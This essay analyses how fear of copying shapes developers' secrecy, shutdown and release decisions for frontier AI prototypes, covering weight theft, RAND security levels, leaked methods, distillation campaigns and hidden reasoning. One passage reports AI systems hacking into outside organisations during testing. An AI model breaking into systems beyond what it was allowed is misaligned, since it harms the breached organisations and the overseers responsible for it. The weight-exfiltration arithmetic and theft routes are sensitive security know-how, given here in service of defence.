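# How the fear of copying shapes secrecy, shutdown and release decisions for powerful AI prototypes

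## What a developer must decide when a prototype can be copied

A frontier model is an AI system at least as capable as any other that exists when it is built. Few companies can afford to build one. Occasionally, one of them builds a system with a new level of capability but cannot yet reliably control it or safely release it to the public. Such a system is a *prototype*. A later system with similar capability and better control or stronger safeguards is its *successor*. OpenAI believed it had a prototype in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. Anthropic believed the same in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, only to selected partners.

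A developer has limited time to keep a prototype locked up while it builds a successor, because rivals may copy the prototype or build its equal first. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to actors its developer did not choose. Fear of proliferation affects four decisions: whether to keep the work secret, whether to shut the prototype down and build a more controllable successor, whom to give access, and what barriers to put into a public release.

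### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers using a large body of data. The finished numbers are the *weights*, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) treats the weights as the asset most worth guarding, because they are the product of everything the developer paid for (chips, data, research).

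RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that hardware makes up about half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff most of the rest.

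The final run also accounts for only a minority of the spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth went into the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs' shares were about 23% and 12%. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI relies on. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that the company's total bill for computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

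Copying a trained model can take an afternoon. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Running a model of this size takes serious hardware, but the cost per use is modest. RAND put it in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Willison counted seven providers already offering Kimi K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. Such a provider can sell the model without having paid anything toward its training.

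Knowledge can also be copied cheaply, though less perfectly. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who already knows can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research computing on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, and with only three companies in the sample, they call the evidence inconclusive. The reasoning is plausible, but their data cannot show how much followers save.

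### How a capability spreads

There are four routes.

- Stolen weights: an intruder or an insider takes the file itself and gets the complete model.
- Distillation: a rival collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains its own model on them, so that it acquires some of the original's abilities.
- Leaked methods: techniques get out through code, documents or conversation, and a rival uses them to build a model of its own.
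- Independent rediscovery: another team reaches the same result through its own research, sometimes with no more help than the knowledge that it is possible.

A defence against one way of copying a model may not prevent another. Refusing to release a model stops outsiders from distilling it, since they can't query it, but the model file can still be stolen once training ends. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

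Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that stolen weights give the copier immediate capability, while a stolen method is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Such an actor may gain more from the method than from any one model, because it can use the method in every model it builds afterwards.

Security does not protect against rediscovery. The developer's only protection against it is its *lead*, the time a rival needs to reach the developer's current capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some techniques give an advantage for weeks and others might give one for years.

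### What developers fear from a copy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts AI's threats to national security into rival states, rogue actors and systems that escape human control. A copied prototype could worsen any of these threats.

A rival may race harder even if its attempt at copying fails, because news of a breakthrough shows competitors where to aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, partly because it was unsure the model was safe and partly because it was reluctant to start a race. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that the primary concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent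 military superiority or repression. He argued that distillation cannot give China equal capability but can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

A copied prototype may give a malicious user a weapon. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse, but whoever runs a copy might do neither. According to the Russian report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that distillation was no serious commercial threat to Anthropic, and that he worried more that another system would inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards against their harmful use.

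A less careful copier may also lose control of the system. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's concern about speeding up developers whose systems would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Incidents in 2026 gave this concern some support. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several, including OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI had hacked into the startup Hugging Face, and Anthropic's admission nine days later that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluation runs. If the original developers can lose control of a model during testing, a less prepared copier with the same capability would presumably do so more often.

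Each of these fears gives a developer reason to act differently. A developer worried about a race has reason to say nothing. One worried about attacks wants to warn defenders, which means admitting that the capability exists. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it told the public that such capabilities would soon proliferate, in an announcement quoted in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026). A developer worried about careless copiers might want to give them its safety techniques, which is hard to reconcile with *closed research*, the policy of withholding methods, results and code from outsiders by default.

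### The options, and which of them a developer can undo

Once a prototype works, its developer has roughly six choices.

| Option | What outsiders get | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | Nothing, barring a leak | Yes, by announcing or releasing it later |
| Announce it but withhold it | Knowledge that the capability exists | Partly: it can release the model, but cannot take back the news |
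| Restrict access | Selected users query the model | Mostly: it can cut users off, but they keep the outputs they collected |
| Release it with safeguards | The public queries the model within limits | Mostly, as with restricted access, though far more people hold outputs |
| Publish the weights | The complete model | No |
| Shut it down and rebuild | Nothing until the successor arrives | Yes while the weights stay in storage; after deletion, only by training again |

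A developer can keep a model secret from the public and still use it. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. *Restricted access* means that selected users can run the model while its weights stay on the developer's computers.

A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It began releasing larger and larger versions in May 2019 and released the full model that November, after the feared harms had not appeared. The Decoder suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available. The industry then settled on release with safeguards, in which companies tested a model before launch and trained it to refuse certain requests. Anthropic combined two of the options in June 2026, when it launched one model in two versions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the public version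 did not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation. A developer can also quickly withdraw a model it hosts. That same month, Anthropic abruptly disabled both versions for all customers to comply with a US government order.

A developer cannot withdraw an *open-weight model* in this way, because anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines, as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* explains. Releasing the weights can still be a good decision. Amodei's July statement calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because users pay only for the computing needed to run them. But a developer that is unsure whether a capability is dangerous can hold back the weights and still publish them later, whereas it cannot reverse a release if the capability turns out to be dangerous.

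Shutting down and rebuilding is the most drastic form of restraint. OpenAI took a small step in that direction in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Every cautious option takes time that a developer cannot recover. A company that waits three months loses three months of its lead, whether or not the wait made anyone safer.

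### Why motives are hard to read

Withholding a prototype keeps it from competitors as well as criminals. When OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, some researchers saw a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. A similar argument followed Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos in April 2026. A Bloomberg article, published in Ukrainian translation by iPress as *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, pointed out that the company was short of computing power, that the model was expensive to run, and that a narrow release would make distillation by Chinese rivals harder. Any of these reasons could have justified the restriction without a safety concern.

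Stratechery takes the commercial reading furthest. It argues that the leading laboratories have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that others then distil and turn into commodities, so they need a way to protect their work. In its view, Anthropic's safety policies keep providing that protection. The company retains customers' data for 30 days to catch abuse, and it limited the help its model gives to people building rival models. Stratechery thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and finds that more worrying than cynicism would be.

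This account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that distillation poses no serious commercial threat, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is right. Amodei's stated goals do not settle the question. The July statement says that shielding American companies from competition was never the aim. It opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which is stronger evidence because the ban would have shielded Anthropic. But it also calls for a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls, both of which would help the company.

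A developer's actions when restraint is expensive are better evidence of its motives than its statements. In late November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's view that this is a very substantial delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The sacrifice looks real, but one of its two main purposes was to secure the weights against theft, and a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect its most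 valuable file. The other purpose, better alignment (getting the model to behave as people intend), is somewhat stronger evidence of a safety motive.

Outside review helps because someone other than the developer reaches the verdict. In April 2026, most of the first accounts of what Anthropic's model could do came from the company and a few early partners. Lotz reports that by November, Anthropic had embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. The value of their findings as evidence depends on whether they are free to publish ones the company dislikes.

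A third kind of evidence is consistency, on which Anthropic's critics have been most pointed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of charges in October 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that they include $500 billion in computing deals, a secret chip-design team, handing 26% of internal research and development tasks to Claude, and quiet changes to safety commitments. Amodei answered with nine decisions that had cost the company money and conceded that it could have handled some of the criticism better, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He also defended the "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible, and which works only if the company stays at the frontier.

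This defence is weak because it fits almost any record. Holding a model back counts as responsibility, and spending heavily to keep up counts as staying at the frontier. Calvin proposed swapping the names as a simpler check, and argued that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have taken them as proof that it put profit before safety.

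## Stolen weights and leaked methods

A developer that withholds a prototype still has to keep its weights on computers to train, test and use it internally, and employees, suppliers and cloud providers can reach some of those computers. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, deceiving or bribing employees, tampering with equipment and breaking in with weapons. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

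Many of these routes are independent. A company can secure its main servers and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, and network security won't stop a bribed engineer from leaking it.

### How developers protect the file

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Most people who work with a model only need to run it, so a developer can give them a narrow software interface that returns the model's answers but does not let them copy the weights. Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about how few people should keep full access. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

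Developers use screening and shared control for people who keep access to the weights. Screening means background checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour and, at the strictest level, occasional integrity tests. Shared control means nobody can open the weights alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account would still need a second person's approval.

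Developers can also isolate the servers that hold the weights, either partly, by cutting most of their connections, or completely, by disconnecting them from every outside network. Complete isolation is hard to combine with selling access to the model, since customers have to reach it. As a compromise, developers can limit how much data leaves the servers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND described five classes of attacker by their staff, time and money, then asked which defences would stop each class. This produced five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which much of the industry's later discussion has used.

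| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
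| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use |
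| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes everything below it. The assurance gets weaker toward the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system thwarts most of them. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-level attacks per year.

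In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the highest security level, impossible to achieve. It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Given this disagreement, SL4 and SL5 look more like informed guesses than tested standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into concrete requirements for AI data centres.

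### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

Most trade secrets are small files. The weights of a frontier model are enormous, and this gives the defender an unusual advantage. The time to move them over a network is

*time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second.*

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 9 days. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about three months.

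A cap on how fast data can leave a company's systems gives defenders time to notice a theft, though it does not make theft impossible. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 and described them as the one control in its programme specific to protecting weights. It hoped to lower the limits until stealing a model unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken in. Anthropic also found it useful that the limits made engineers work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

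There are several ways for this defence to fail.

- The attacker may be patient. Nine days helps only if someone looks during those nine days, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.
- The file may be smaller than assumed. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes a somewhat worse model and halves the transfer time.
- Ordinary traffic may provide cover. A service that generates a million tokens per second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second of text alone. At that rate a terabyte takes less than three days, so a busy public model cannot have a very low cap on its total traffic.
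- The thief may not use the network. A terabyte fits on a drive that fits in a pocket, so the developer also has to control who enters the room and what they carry out.
- The thief may be able to change the limit. This is why SL4 calls for limits built into hardware, which an intruder with control of the software cannot switch off.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both sides may be right, but about different systems. A prototype used by a few dozen employees produces little text, so a tight cap would hardly affect their work. A public model with millions of users produces far more, which makes it a much worse candidate. Secrecy and weight security therefore support each other, because a developer that serves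 fewer people can limit output more tightly.

### What developers say they meet

Developers rarely state a RAND level for their own systems. Anthropic has published more about its security than most, and its account shows that a company's security claims depend heavily on which attackers it excludes.

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, before determining whether the model was dangerous enough to need it. The security half of the standard involved more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers using broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about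 ten other groups with comparable resources. The company excluded these because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

ASL-3 also didn't cover theft by "sophisticated insiders", by which Anthropic meant anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Despite the matching number, it was meant to provide less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop even a leading member of the research team.

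Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole field, so they do not show which level Google's own servers meet. At least some developers have been below SL2. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, although the practice was declining.

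Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a certain capability threshold. The company had also promised to delete weights that it could not secure. Version 3 of the policy moved many of the future goals into a public roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the new version also required security to cover insider threats, and Anthropic recommended that the industry aim for RAND's SL4 and guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive.

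In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of the roadmap's most ambitious security research from mid-May to the end of September, so that the same people could work on a long list of ordinary improvements due by July 2027. This may well have been the right order, since a thief uses the weakest point. But the company also wrote that it now doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. RAND's SL5 requires such a network, so if Anthropic is right, the first models worth a billion-dollar theft will exist before anyone can protect them against one.

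By August, Anthropic's concern had shifted toward hacking. The security blog rud.is (2026) notes that offensive cyber capability is not one of the four threats that Anthropic's policy formally tracks, yet it led to more changes in the company's August risk report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security. That makes sense, because a model that can break into networks is more valuable to thieves and also makes theft easier. In November, Amodei disclosed a training delay intended partly to protect the weights.

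All of these are a company's statements about itself. Outside experts reviewed the original design of the ASL-3 controls, which is some reassurance. But the August report showed that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were part of ASL-3's deployment controls, not its protections against theft, but a company that missed this failure for eleven months could also miss a gap in its weight security, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

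### Methods fit in a person's memory

A researcher who changes jobs can't memorise a trillion weights, but can remember why last month's training run worked and take that knowledge along. Limits on outgoing data can't stop this kind of leak, because a page of notes is only a few kilobytes and crosses even a 1-megabit connection in a fraction of a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a workshop of 20 experts to help extend RAND's five levels to methods. They found that the value of an idea has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The transformer, the design underlying modern language models, is compact enough that its core could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it somewhat harder to steal.

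The experts rated human sources as the most serious threat, meaning careless employees at least as much as recruited spies. They also judged that the least capable attackers could feasibly use routes such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these depend on the defender's mistakes and require little skill. A newer worry is that an AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a restricted technique to an employee who is not allowed to see it.

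The main defence is compartmentalisation, or splitting the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second level, this is just a habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. By the fourth, each compartment is encrypted separately, so even a planted employee can reach only one. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which compartments are designed to prevent.

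### What has actually leaked

The public record is short, and it looks rather different from the threat that RAND's highest levels address.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but this didn't affect the ones people had already downloaded, and in July it published the weights of the next version itself. RAND's second, arguable example of an irreversible leak was a model from the French developer Mistral. Its chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so no one needed to break in. Letting outsiders use a model without giving them its weights avoids this risk, but doesn't prevent distillation.

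The best-documented theft of methods involved an insider. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account over about a year, while developing ties to Chinese technology companies. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres and included no frontier model's weights. In January 2026, years after the files had left Google, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The conviction cannot undo whatever others learned from the files. Files copied at that pace would also not have triggered a limit designed to catch a terabyte-sized transfer.

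In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally left internal files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, where the public could read them, and soon afterwards it published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. It blamed human error in both cases. No weights leaked, but other people had copied the code before Anthropic withdrew it. Such code is useful to a rival because it contains the instructions and tools that turn a language model into a working agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count these techniques among the methods worth protecting, since they take few resources to apply and could let a small team get more out of a public model.

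These cases suggest that a developer's first losses will probably come from a trusted partner, a departing employee or a misconfigured system. But they are a biased sample, because careless leaks are more likely to become public than thefts that a competent intelligence service has taken care to hide.

### Are the laboratories already penetrated?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China's government has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier AI laboratory. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and staff at leading laboratories. Insiders told them that state-backed thieves were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher mentioned a running joke that the researcher's company was the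 leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

The public incidents they cite are real, but none shows that Chinese actors have obtained the weights of an American frontier model. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, an engineer took trade secrets from Google, and a state-backed group obtained a key that opened data on Microsoft's servers. They also link to reports of a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, in which a hacker read employees' discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. These incidents show sustained interest and some success in stealing methods and breaching cloud providers.

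The lack of public evidence of theft probably doesn't count for much on its own, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Chinese developers have put a lot of effort into distilling American models, which is some indirect evidence against regular theft of weights, since a company that already had the originals would have little reason to distill them. But an intelligence agency might have stolen weights and kept them from those developers.

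The word "penetrated" also covers anything from a single informant to the regular theft of complete models. A foreign service has penetrated a laboratory if it has one informant there or can read a few employees' messages. That seems likely to have happened at some laboratories at least, given how many people know the methods and how modest the defences were in 2025. Regular theft of complete models is a much stronger claim, and it rests on anonymous testimony in a partly redacted document written by people who want the government to prepare for a secured national project. A developer deciding how to handle a prototype should probably assume that a determined state will learn its main ideas, but that the weights can still be protected.

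### What strong security costs

The lower security levels, SL1 and SL2, add little burden because they are mostly good practice that any careful technology company should follow anyway. Anthropic wrote that its tighter review of code changes did not slow engineers much, partly because Claude helped with the routine reviews.

The burdens become noticeable at the third level and severe above it, especially when protecting methods. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel rules, checks on social media posts, duties to report personal relationships, and remote work only from approved places. The fifth adds government-style vetting, a ban on remote work on sensitive methods, and living quarters on site. A laboratory run this way would lose some of the people it competes for. The workshop's experts mostly agreed that strong protection would require such measures and that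 they would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the ideas were worth protecting this way.

A developer with a close rival has less commercial reason to adopt strong security than one with a long lead, even though a stolen model would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. As a rough illustration, suppose that strong security slows research by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress per year, and that a successful theft would wipe out the developer's whole lead. If the lead is one year, the security is commercially worthwhile once it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by 10 percentage points. If the lead is four months, it has to reduce that chance by 30 points. The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure could easily be half or double that, but at any figure a shorter lead weakens the commercial case for security.

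A developer that tightens security bears the full slowdown in research, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. This supports Nevo's argument, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that market forces alone will not produce the highest level of protection. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, guessed that the company's leaders knew about the spying but expected at most a minor penalty for weak security, whereas they expected to lose everything if they fell behind.

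## Copying a model by querying it

A developer that keeps its weights perfectly secure can still lose much of their value to distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers the developer sells. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a rival distils someone else's model, usually in secret and against the terms of use.

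### How distillation works

The copier first collects prompts that require the skill it wants to copy, such as thousands of programming problems. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then trains the weaker model (the student) until the student gives similar answers to the same prompts.

The amount of copied data can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

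The original method used more than the answers. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A model that sorts pictures gives each possible label *k* a score *z(k)*, then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p(k) = exp(z(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(j) ÷ T)*

*T* is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 5, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the three labels probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. A temperature of 2 gives 69%, 25% and 6%, which makes the unlikely labels easier for the student to learn from. Training then minimises

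*loss = −Σ p(k) × log q(k)*

where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match. Even the probabilities of wrong labels are useful, because they tell the student which things the teacher finds similar. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction for how rarely it guessed that digit.

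A language model also produces probabilities for each next token, but a customer usually sees only the finished text. The student's loss at each step is then *−log q(the token the teacher wrote)*, where *q* is the student's probability for that token. Over many samples, this averages out to the loss against the teacher's full probabilities at a temperature of 1, but each answer reveals only one draw from them. Copiers make up for this by collecting many answers. They can also discard bad ones, for example by running the code and keeping only what works.

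A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts at a task, and training then rewards the student for high grades. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude this way.

### What a student learns, and what it misses

A student model learns reasoning well when it is trained on a teacher model's written-out reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard mathematics contest after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions from R1. It solved only 47% after training by trial and error without a teacher.

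Copying transfers knowledge less reliably when the examples don't cover it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but the copies had mostly picked up its style. Tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training answers barely covered.

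Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect. The finding could still be consistent with the 2023 result, since today's student models are far larger and may already contain the relevant biological knowledge. Distillation could then help by improving how they reason with it.

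A distilled copy does not get the original model's safeguards, because the developer's filters run outside the model and a copier has no reason to collect refusals. It also still takes computing power to make, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The campaigns Anthropic has reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

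A single request in such a campaign seems harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It wrote that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

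Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to senators and White House officials dated 10 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the alleged activity at 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and citing much larger figures.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
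|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
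| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Written-out reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Fourteen days in July | Over 12.1 million | Written-out reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July | Over 3.4 million | Written-out reasoning |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the July figure for DeepSeek and the total for Zhipu.

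Some of this traffic came from the copiers' own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of the answers for training. One forwarded request came from a user who was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic thought this user was likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military.

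Querying a model on this scale costs little by the standards of AI development. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $7.5 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.8 implied by *Behold Mythos!*, about $25 per million output tokens. Long programming tasks could easily cost ten times as much, but that would still be only about 1.5% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

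All these counts come from Anthropic, which had an interest in them because it was preparing to sell shares in 2026 and wanted Washington to punish the copiers. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter noted in Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that the accusation could also hurt the company, because investors might doubt that it can defend its profits. Some corroboration came from the US government on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists StepFun among the six, though it is not one of Anthropic's seven. It is unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the American developers.

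Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, and none of the six companies responded to questions about the advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce called the wider American accusations baseless and a double standard, and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

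### Hiding the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the model reasoned at length before answering, but users saw only a summary of that reasoning. Written-out reasoning is valuable to anyone copying a model, and OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it. OpenAI also wanted to leave the raw reasoning untrained so that the company could monitor it, and did not want to show users whatever the unpolished text might contain.

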